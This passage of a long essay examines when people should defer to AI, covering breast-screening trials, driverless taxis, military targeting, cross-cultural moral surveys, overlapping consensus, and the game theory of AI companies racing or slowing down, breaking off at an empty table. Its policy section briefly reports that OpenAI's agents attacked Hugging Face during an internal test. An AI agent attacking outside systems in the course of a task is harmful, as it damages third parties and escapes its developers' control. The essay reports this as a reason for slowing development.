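*The Age of AI* used mammograms as its example of deference. The best evidence now comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the program sorted scans by risk and gave the radiologists advice. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest risk score, and one read the rest.

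In an early analysis of 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the later figures as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with radiologists doing 44 percent less reading with AI.

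Some cancers found by screening would never have made the woman ill, so finding more is not always a benefit. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. There were 12 percent fewer with AI, but this difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

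The table mostly supports the arrangement in the trial. Doctors can check the program's record against biopsies and later diagnoses, and a mistaken recall is reversible, though a missed cancer may not be. When the health service sets the threshold for recall, it can decide how many false alarms are worth one more cancer found, which is partly a question of values. The effect on others is a reason for caution if many hospitals use the same program.

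The MASAI trial supports less deference than the book's example suggests. A radiologist read every scan, which makes the diagnosis a partnership. The hospital deferred to the program only on whether a second radiologist should also read the scan. The trial did not test having the program read scans alone.

In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, the program acted as an independent third reader, and the two radiologists did not see its results. If it gave a scan a high enough score, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers did better than the usual two. This arrangement reduces automation bias by keeping the program's advice from influencing the radiologists' first judgments, but it does not save labour.

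### Driving

The book assigned cars to partnership, on the model of an airline autopilot, but partnership has proved awkward. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative for the engineers' association IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous situation is when people are told to sit there because the system works 99 percent of the time. They stop paying attention, as the safety driver did in the fatal Uber crash, and then struggle to take over. At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, a driver who needs five seconds to understand what is happening travels 150 metres in that time.

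Driverless taxis avoid this handover because the passenger never drives. The operator limits the cars to areas it has mapped, and there the passenger defers to the car. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which runs such taxis in American cities, published a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars led to 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injury, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers.

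Swiss Re supplied the figures for human drivers, but Waymo staff helped write the study, so the comparison was only partly independent. It also provides little evidence about snow or country roads, and is far too small to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. American drivers have about 1.25 or fewer fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without one to be 95 percent confident that its cars do better.

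Even so, the table supports deferring to a driverless car within strict geographical limits over relying on an inattentive driver to rescue a supervised one. Insurers can check the driverless car's record, the car can usually stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, and the company can answer for its accidents. Where the technology isn't good enough for that, a better partnership is one like automatic emergency braking, in which the person drives and the machine monitors, so her attention doesn't lapse because she has nothing to do.

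Pedestrians bear part of the risk of driverless cars without having chosen them, which is a reason for public authorities to decide where the cars may operate. A company might be satisfied with a car that protects its passengers well but protects cyclists poorly.

### Choosing targets in war

The book called for strict limits on military AI, and nearly every factor supports them. Killing is irreversible, and the people at risk include civilians who have no say. Deciding how many of their deaths a military aim could justify is a moral judgment. Checking whether a decision was correct is also much harder than in medicine. A biopsy shows whether a shadow was cancer, but after an airstrike nobody may be left who can establish whether a dead man was a fighter, and the army that killed him has an interest in the answer.

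The main factor on the other side is how reliable the system is compared with soldiers. A system that distinguished fighters from civilians better than frightened soldiers do could save lives. But an army would need a trustworthy record of the system's performance to know this, and such a record is the hardest evidence to get.

A rule that a human must approve each target may achieve little. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, although they knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts.

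At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 names in under six hours. If the reported error rate was right, about 100 of those names would be wrong, and the officer would have no realistic chance of finding them. The officer is nominally a partner but in practice defers to the system. For meaningful human control, officers would need enough time and independent information to reject a name, and there would have to be limits on where and against whom the army may use the system.

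The case for constraint is weaker when the target is an incoming missile. Defensive systems can fire at a missile faster than a person could decide to, and waiting for that decision may kill the people the systems protect. An army can reasonably defer to such a system in a fixed area, against objects of a certain speed and size, if the army keeps civilian aircraft away. The answers in the table therefore differ among military uses.

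### Changing the choice

According to the book, these answers will probably change as AI systems improve. They can also change because people lose skills, conditions differ from those in the tests, or a vendor replaces the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program on scans from Norway. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 percent with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, going from 45.0 to 44.5 percent.

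The MASAI trial used the older version, so a hospital that installs the newer one relies on a program the trial did not test. The newer version seems better, but mainly on cancers that screening was already finding. You can't see this from an overall accuracy score, so there is good reason to repeat the important checks after each update.

The vendor should not decide whether its own update deserves more deference. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that professions or institutions set the boundaries of delegation according to how sensitive the task is. For screening, radiologists and the health service could set them, with some say for the women they screen. A sensible arrangement would let any competent operator tighten a limit at once if something looks wrong, but require the agreement of those who are accountable for the risk before anyone loosens it. Tightening can also do harm if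 it takes a life-saving program out of use, so the operator's decision should get a quick review.

A move towards deference is harder to reverse than it looks, even when each of the system's decisions is reversible. Suppose a screening programme handles 100,000 scans a year and has two radiologists read each one, for a total of 200,000 readings. If software cuts that by 44 percent, 112,000 readings remain. If the programme lets its staff shrink to match and later loses confidence in the software, it will need 79 percent more readings than its remaining staff provide. It cannot hire radiologists who were never trained, and it will probably have committed the savings elsewhere.

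The remaining radiologists may also be less able to judge whether they should go back. Experienced doctors may lose skill, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that juniors may not develop it, because they learn from the routine tasks that organisations automate first. People then have to handle the rare, difficult cases without practice on easy ones. The paper proposes giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, and choosing tasks for juniors that are just beyond their current ability.

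In the screening example, 88,000 scans get a single reading. Giving a random tenth of them a second reading would add 8,800 readings, or about 8 percent more work. This would keep more radiologists in practice and show what the software's sorting misses. Whether it is worth the money depends on how likely the screening programme is to need the extra capacity, which nobody can estimate well at the start.

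This argument for keeping staff holds only where there are enough staff to begin with. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes already lack radiologists, and that new guidelines extending screening to younger and older women will add to their work. A programme that cannot find two readers for every scan will still lack them if it refuses AI, and it may screen fewer women as a result. But using AI to cover a shortage does not commit a hospital to training fewer radiologists. The hospital should make that decision separately, after seeing how the AI performs over several years.

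## Disagreement about values, and agreement without shared foundations

A hospital and its radiologists can usually agree on how far to rely on an AI program because they all want to find cancers early. A common ethic would also need the agreement of people who want different things. There is some hope of reaching it, because many arguments about AI are not clashes of values.

### Facts, words and values

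Suppose two governments are negotiating over a drone that selects its own targets, and only one of them wants to ban it. They may disagree about a fact, such as how often the drone mistakes farmers for fighters. They may disagree about what "human control" means, if one thinks an officer must approve each attack and the other thinks it is enough for a commander to decide where and when the drone may operate. Or they may have a moral disagreement, where they agree about the error rate and what the officer does, but one of them still believes a machine should never choose whom to kill, even if fewer civilians would die.

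A joint trial, scored in a way both governments accept, could settle the argument about error rates. For arguments about words, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. If the governments stop saying "human control" and describe who does what before each attack, they may find they want the same arrangement. Neither a trial nor a definition will change the mind of someone who thinks machines must not choose whom to kill. The governments then have to persuade each other, compromise, or find a rule that each can accept for its own reasons.

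Most real arguments mix factual, verbal and moral disagreements. How long a trial should last depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly a moral question. Once a law requires "human control", the definition of that term determines which weapons are legal, so governments may dispute it for reasons unrelated to language. Separating these disagreements is still useful, because people who mistake a factual disagreement for a moral one will not look for the evidence that could end it.

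### What people in different countries say they want

The largest study of moral differences over AI used the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in up to nine ways, including number of people, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

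The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared the younger group in roughly three out of four dilemmas about age. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

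These clusters can make the world look more divided than it is. The method sorts countries into groups no matter how similar they are. It also rescales each preference to show how far a country is from the average country, so a small difference in a preference that everyone shares can look as large as a real conflict. Most of the differences Awad and colleagues describe are in the strength of a preference rather than its direction.

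Some of the differences may also reflect people's circumstances rather than their values. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The researchers suspect that these people are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. Where few crossings have working lights, crossing illegally is weak evidence of recklessness. A Finn and a Nigerian could therefore agree that reckless people should bear more of the risk and still answer differently.

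The sample is weak because visitors chose to take part. The researchers accept that it probably represents people with internet access and an interest in driverless cars better than it represents the populations of their countries. The dilemmas were also unrealistic, because there was never any uncertainty about who everyone was or who would die.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, raised a more serious objection, that people in the Moral Machine had to choose whom to kill and couldn't answer that the car should ignore age or sex. They put simplified versions of the dilemmas to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent chose to treat both groups equally when that was an option.

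The wording explains part of this result. As Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the first two options mentioned killing and the option to treat people equally did not. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore sex. The reply also reports on 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine who could set a slider for each preference, with equality in the middle. They still favoured the young, but they no longer favoured people of high status. The website set each slider's starting position based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. So there is good evidence that people want cars to save more lives and ignore social status, but their preferences about age depend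 on how researchers ask.

A smaller study addresses the choice between constraint and partnership more directly. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 348 people to imagine an ideal future AI, for example one that manages a home or helps a team. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to have control over the AI and to feel connected to it.

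| | Importance of control | Importance of connection | Want AI to set the terms of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 4.21 | 2.61 | 20% |
| African Americans | 4.08 | 3.13 | 20% |
| Chinese | 3.72 | 3.81 | 52% |

Ge and colleagues attribute these answers to how people see themselves. Someone who sees herself as separate from her surroundings will want to control them, while someone who sees herself as part of them will be more willing to let them influence her. The Chinese respondents still rated control well above the middle of the scale, so the results don't support the idea that only Westerners care about controlling AI. But about half of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, which could matter a great deal if countries had to agree on when people should defer to AI.

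The samples were small, and the Chinese respondents were younger, richer and more often male than the others, though the differences in answers remained after the researchers adjusted for these demographics. Language is harder to adjust for, because the Americans answered in English and the Chinese in Chinese, and "control" may suggest domination in one language and careful management in the other. Some of the apparent difference in values could therefore come from how each group understood the word.

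Trust in AI varies more widely. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. This could reflect different values, but it could also reflect different alternatives, since a chatbot that gives decent medical advice is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor. Around 70 percent of respondents thought AI needed regulation, so people can trust AI and still want limits on it.

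### Disagreement inside a country

National averages also hide how much people within a country disagree. In Ge and colleagues' study, differences between the three groups accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in how much people valued control, and the rest was among people in the same group. African American respondents were close to European Americans on control but fell between them and Chinese respondents on connection, so findings about Americans depend on which Americans researchers survey.

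People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, had participants judge accidents as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Their preferences differed strongly by role. They tended to favor protecting whoever they imagined being, though they cared more about saving the greater number as more lives were at stake. Two people with the same values may disagree about driverless cars because one drives to work and the other walks.

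Some researchers have proposed settling such disagreements with an algorithm that infers each Moral Machine user's preferences and combines them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a simple case with a majority and a minority whose members each agree among themselves. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority prevails in a smaller share of disputed accidents than its share of the population. Using each region's own preferences would not solve this, because every region has minorities too. *What should AI see?* (2022) adds that regional rules may lead to moral relativism, and that a rule based on the majority's intuitions may systematically discriminate against vulnerable groups.

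What people prefer can also differ from what is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that such proposals use survey data as a proxy for moral facts, and *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) calls it an error to infer what a machine ought to do from what people say they would do. Awad and colleagues mostly avoid this error, since they say public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They mention a German ethics commission that in 2017 opposed any distinction by age, contrary to the preference of most Moral Machine users. Surveys are useful to such a commission because they show which decisions it will have to explain to the public.

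### Trust as a relationship

Surveys ask everyone the same questions, but those questions may come from one tradition. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that this has happened with trust. The European Union's guidelines and similar frameworks treat trustworthiness as a property of a system, one that its makers can design, test and certify. The paper starts instead from Ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that people become persons through their relationships with others, and that good actions express care and solidarity and help the community flourish.

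On this account, trusting someone means accepting that she could hurt you and expecting her to be honest, responsive and committed to you. A program cannot meet those expectations, so trust in AI is trust in the people behind it, who have to earn it over a long time. Suppose a clinic in rural Namibia wants to use a program that diagnoses tuberculosis. Certification would establish how accurate the program is and whether its documents are in order. Amugongo and colleagues would also want the developers to work with the community from the start and record whom they consulted and how the program reflects those people's values. If patients have good reason to distrust the clinic, perhaps because officials once used their records against them, a better accuracy score will not remove that reason.

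They also want to replace the principle of respect for autonomy, which protects each patient's right to decide for herself, with a principle of respect for persons, under which both her choices and her ties to others matter. A patient might reasonably want her family to help decide whether to follow the program.

The danger is that "the community" may mean its most powerful members. A young woman may not want her uncles to know her diagnosis. Amugongo and colleagues answer that African communitarianism combines solidarity with the dignity of every individual. That gives her grounds to object to her uncles' involvement, but the clinic still needs a rule about who makes the final decision, and a rule that lets her decide looks much like respect for autonomy.

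Ubuntu also adds a consideration about when to defer to AI, which is whether a program's makers will admit it when an update makes the program worse. A doctor can't learn this from the program's good record, though she can learn that it is usually right about patients like hers. People who have never heard of Ubuntu can see why the makers' candor matters. Amugongo and colleagues point to related ideas in Confucianism, Russian philosophy, Latin American traditions and feminist ethics, and they want to improve existing frameworks, not replace them. So a difference between traditions can be a reason to add to a common principle instead of giving it up.

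### Whether agreement needs a shared foundation

Relativists hold that moral judgments are true only relative to the standards of some society. If they are right, societies that disagree about whether machines should sentence criminals may have no shared fact to discover. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought there were no objective moral facts, argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral views vary because ways of life do, and that this explains the variation better than the idea that some societies perceive moral truths more clearly than others.

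Moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, reply that disagreement is weak evidence against them. People disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves, even though the question had a correct answer. Much moral disagreement also comes from different factual beliefs or circumstances, as may disagreement about crossing the road illegally. Relativists can answer that telescopes eventually helped astronomers settle their question, and that ethics has no comparable instrument.

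Governments cannot wait for philosophers to settle this. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on the website LessWrong, warns against hoping for universal moral agreement. It recommends reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting one's principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. This can make each person's views more coherent, but two careful people may still disagree. The essay accepts this and, like Boyd, imagines many AI systems with different values. The users of those systems would still need common rules for roads and weapons.

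Another of Rawls's ideas, the overlapping consensus, helps more here. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could share a just constitution. He answered that each group could accept the same political principles for reasons found in its own doctrine. A believer may support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because the state should not interfere in religion.

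In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that societies could agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why the norms were right, and even about whether to express them in the language of rights. One of his examples was a group of Buddhist reformers in Thailand who supported human rights and democracy because of the Buddhist commitment to non-violence rather than any Western theory about individuals. Taylor hoped that people who had first agreed on norms would later come to understand one another's reasons.

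In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges often agree on the result of a case, and on a modest rule that explains it, without agreeing on any general theory. People can also agree to protect an endangered species even if one values nature for its own sake and another is thinking of future medicines. Sunstein advised people who can't agree on an abstract principle to discuss particular cases.

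*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied this idea to AI policy, where researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, are split from those who worry about much more powerful future systems. It proposed that the two groups cooperate on policies they both want, such as limits on military AI, when their underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Such researchers often attend the same conferences and share a professional interest in influencing policy. Rival governments have much less in common, so the idea may work less well for them.

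### Testing both ideas on one rule

*The Age of AI* proposed that AI should take no irrevocable action without some form of human control. Suppose governments shorten this to "no irrevocable action without human authorization".

Many traditions could support the rule for different reasons, which looks like an overlapping consensus. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, could accept it because nobody can correct an irreversible mistake. A Catholic might believe that only a human being may decide to take a life. A follower of Ubuntu could insist on someone who can answer to the people harmed. A general, whatever his philosophy, doesn't want anyone under him, human or machine, to start a war without orders.

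Rawls distinguished such a consensus from a mere truce. His example of a truce was sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who often tolerated each other only because neither side could win, and either side would have stopped once it was strong enough. A government that supports the rule because its own automated weapons are inferior may likewise drop it after catching up. Even the sincere utilitarian will want an exception once machines make fewer fatal mistakes than officers do, while the Catholic will not. It would be prudent for them to discuss this disagreement while they still support the same rule and are on good terms.

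Their reasons also affect how they interpret the rule. The general is satisfied if an officer in a bunker gives the order. Someone who accepts the rule for Ubuntu's reasons may ask whether the victims' families could ever find out who that officer was.

Sunstein's approach would start with cases. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and that an implanted defibrillator should shock a failing heart without waiting for permission. Both actions are irrevocable, so a rule requiring a person's permission for irrevocable actions would wrongly require it for the shock, unless the doctor authorised every later shock when she implanted the device.

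But if one decision can authorise many later actions, the rule may allow almost anything. If a ship's crew switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and it fires forty times that night, the crew may have authorised all forty shots or none of them. The word "irrevocable" is no clearer, since it could also describe sending an email.

So the participants would do better to agree on a narrower rule, such as "a legally authorized person must order each launch of a nuclear weapon". The American and Chinese presidents affirmed something close to this in 2024. A utilitarian and a Catholic can both tell what the rule forbids. But it doesn't help a hospital, and it covers very few of the decisions that a common ethic is supposed to guide.

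Governments that accept this rule may still disagree about how it applies. If a warning system reports that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends a launch, the officer may simply follow it. He has then authorised the launch, but deferred to the machine about whether an attack was under way. One government might think this satisfies the rule, while another might think it defeats the rule's purpose.

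Stix and Maas warn that parties who have not examined their disagreements may not know where their agreement stops, and it can break down suddenly when a new question comes up. Settling early can also end a conversation that would have led to a better policy. Stix and Maas therefore treat such agreements as stopgaps. For nuclear launches, a stopgap is probably worth having, because the danger already exists and the narrow rule doesn't prevent anyone from negotiating a better one.

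### Agreement on words alone

Stix and Maas also worry that the parties will agree only on something vague, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Everyone can then stop arguing without accepting any limit on what they do.

Much of the existing agreement on AI ethics may lack shared foundations. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents by governments, companies and other organisations. Five principles each appeared in more than half of them: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73. But the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. For example, two companies could both promise transparency when one means publishing its code and the other means telling customers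 that they are talking to a chatbot.

Most of the documents also came from richer countries, and Africa and Latin America were poorly represented. Only 6 of the 84 mentioned solidarity, which is central to Ubuntu, and only 13 mentioned dignity, the shared value that *Genesis* proposed. The apparent convergence may therefore reflect who writes guidelines more than what humanity agrees on.

Vagueness is especially damaging to a common ethic, because nobody can rely on a rival to keep a principle if they cannot tell whether the rival has broken it. A precise rule that ten countries understand in the same way may therefore do more good than a vague one that all ten have signed.

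Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that clearer wording would not be enough. AI guidelines often resemble the principles of medical ethics, but those principles work in medicine because of the profession around them. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have duties to put the patient's interests first. They have a long professional tradition and tested ways of applying principles to cases, and they can lose their licences. AI developers mostly lack these conditions, and they work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people who use or are affected by their products.

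Some evidence supports him. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave students and professional developers ethical problems to solve. Telling some of them to consider the ACM's code made no noticeable difference to their answers. A short reminder is a weak test of a code, since doctors absorb theirs over years of training, but publishing a list of principles is an even weaker intervention than a reminder.

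Medicine's history suggests that principles need institutions to enforce them. The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, required voluntary consent from participants in medical experiments. Yet the US Public Health Service went on studying untreated syphilis in several hundred black men near Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what the study was or offering them the penicillin that could have cured them. The study stopped in 1972, after a newspaper exposed it, and two years later Congress passed a law that led to compulsory ethics review of research on human subjects.

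This history also supports a reply to Mittelstadt. The principle of consent did not stop the study, but it helped people recognise what was wrong with it and decide what the new review boards should check. A vague principle can do the same for AI. If a program rejects an applicant without explanation, the principle can give the applicant a recognised ground for complaint.

Another reply is that principles often start vague and become precise through use. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" without defining it, and courts have since decided thousands of cases about prison cells, interrogations and deportations. Its drafters could never have agreed on all those answers in advance, and there would probably be no declaration if they had waited until they did.

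But that worked best where a court could interpret the words and governments usually obeyed its rulings. Within a country, judges and regulators can gradually decide what "human oversight" of a welfare program requires. Two rival powers that disagree about whether an officer really authorised a launch have no court that both would obey.

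## Rivalry, verification and who sets the rules

Even when two governments agree on exactly what a rule means, each may gain by breaking it while the other keeps it. Competing companies have the same problem.

### Why rivals break rules they believe in

Suppose states A and B both accept that an officer must approve any strike on the other's forces. A machine could approve strikes much faster. If only one state removes its officers, it gains an advantage worth 4 and the other loses 7, because a state usually loses more by losing a war than it gains by winning one. Each state that removes its officers also makes an accidental war more likely, which lowers both states' results by 3. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. In each cell, A's result comes first.

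| | B keeps its officers | B removes them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its officers | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| A removes them | 1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Whatever B does, A does better by removing its officers. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B keeps its officers, and −6 instead of −10 if B removes them. B is in the same position, so both states remove their officers and end up at −6, although both would have preferred 0. This kind of social dilemma is called a prisoner's dilemma. Two AI developers competing for market share rather than military advantage could face similar payoffs when they decide whether engineers must review the code that AI writes for their next model.

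Repetition can change the result. Suppose each state keeps its officers until the other removes them, and then removes its own for good. A state that cheats gains 1 now and loses 6 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least 1 in 7, a state can't expect to gain by cheating. But the first round may be the last if the winner of a war disarms the loser, or if the first company to automate its research gets too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

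Repetition also works only if cheating is detected. If the chance of another round is one half, inspections that catch a cheat more than 1 time in 6 make cheating unprofitable. The honest state may still find this unacceptable, since it loses 10 in each round before it finds out. Inspections therefore have to reassure the honest state as well as deter cheating, and reassurance usually requires better inspections.

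A shared fear of accidents changes the payoffs. Suppose a near-disaster convinces both states that each automated system lowers each state's payoff by 5, not 3. If only one state removes its officers, it now gets −1, so A would rather keep its officers if B does. If B removes its officers, A gets −12 by keeping its own and −10 by removing them. A should therefore keep its officers only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will do the same. Both states must share the fear, because if B still puts the loss at 3, it will remove its officers, and A will then do better by removing its own. If the loss rises above 7, however, A should keep its officers whatever B does.

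The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had roughly this effect. Within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance. The treaty left out most underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

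A rule that an officer must approve each strike is hard to verify, like a ban on underground nuclear tests. A drone looks the same whether or not a person approves its strikes, and an engineer can change the setting after the inspectors leave. Logs of who approved each strike would help, but they could reveal an army's tactics, and the army could forge them. Alexis Crews, a panellist in Carnegie Council's *L'éthique des agents IA dans la gouvernance mondiale* (2026), suggested borrowing from arms control the idea that other parties must be able to observe, audit and trace what a state does. She noted that no such system yet exists for states' use of AI agents, and that companies report incidents only voluntarily.

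### The argument over slowing down

AI companies have been arguing in public about a similar game. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

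Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk at least as well. When the race is close and one competitor is careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

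A sensible player follows this policy in the version of the game where accidents carry a penalty of 5, since it is careful if it is confident that the others are. But if every developer adopted the policy and none could check what the others were doing internally, each might wait indefinitely for evidence that the others were being careful.

The case against the change is that every developer can make Anthropic's argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down. A company that paused alone and lost billions in revenue would also give governments unusually good evidence that it thought the danger was real. But the pause might only send its customers to less careful companies. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how governments would respond, and in February Anthropic had little reason to be optimistic about their response.

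Rivalry was one reason for the change, but Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the security it had planned for later models might be impossible without government help. The change still damaged trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every such promise by an AI company worthless. In terms of the game, they are now less confident that anyone will keep its officers.

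In July about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but it does not ask for a slowdown itself. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. That is a good reason for a public letter, since people who privately want to cooperate may hold back until they know that others want to as well.

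In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, to check whether it follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

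The first step is probably the most useful, because it supplies the evidence that Anthropic's conditional promises require. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the state, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. He therefore wants governments to require evaluators everywhere.

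The second step faces a legal obstacle. When competitors agree to produce less, customers usually suffer, so courts and regulators are suspicious of such agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the legal risk may deter companies even from cooperation that clearly improves safety. The suspicion is sometimes justified, because a limit on progress could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. A government that permits an agreement would have to check whether it improves safety or protects those companies.

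On the third step, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. A lead over China would let American companies slow down without falling behind. But if the United States proposes that both countries slow down while it is cutting off China's chips, Chinese officials may see the offer as an attempt to keep China behind.

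OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

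Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. His example suggests that AI companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each has selfish reasons not to release a dangerous product. OpenAI's actions give this argument some support. It paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and later shelved a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

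But these delays were short, and self-interest gives a company reason to prevent only harm that would also hurt the company. Even then, it isn't always enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. The crashes that followed did the company enormous damage.

President Trump's objection is about China. He has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to it, which amounts to a belief that the cost of falling behind is very high. If he is right about that cost, an agreement needs better verification, but it doesn't follow that an agreement would be worse than a race. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC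 Meeting* reports. (He and his officials say "superintelligence", or SI, for AI in general.)

On the same day, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Trump therefore seems willing to limit what AI may decide in war but not how fast American companies may develop it. Governments may be able to agree on limits for military decisions while still arguing about the speed of development.

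### What governments have agreed

Governments have produced a large number of texts on AI, and none of those in the table is legally binding.

| Text or process | Who joined | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
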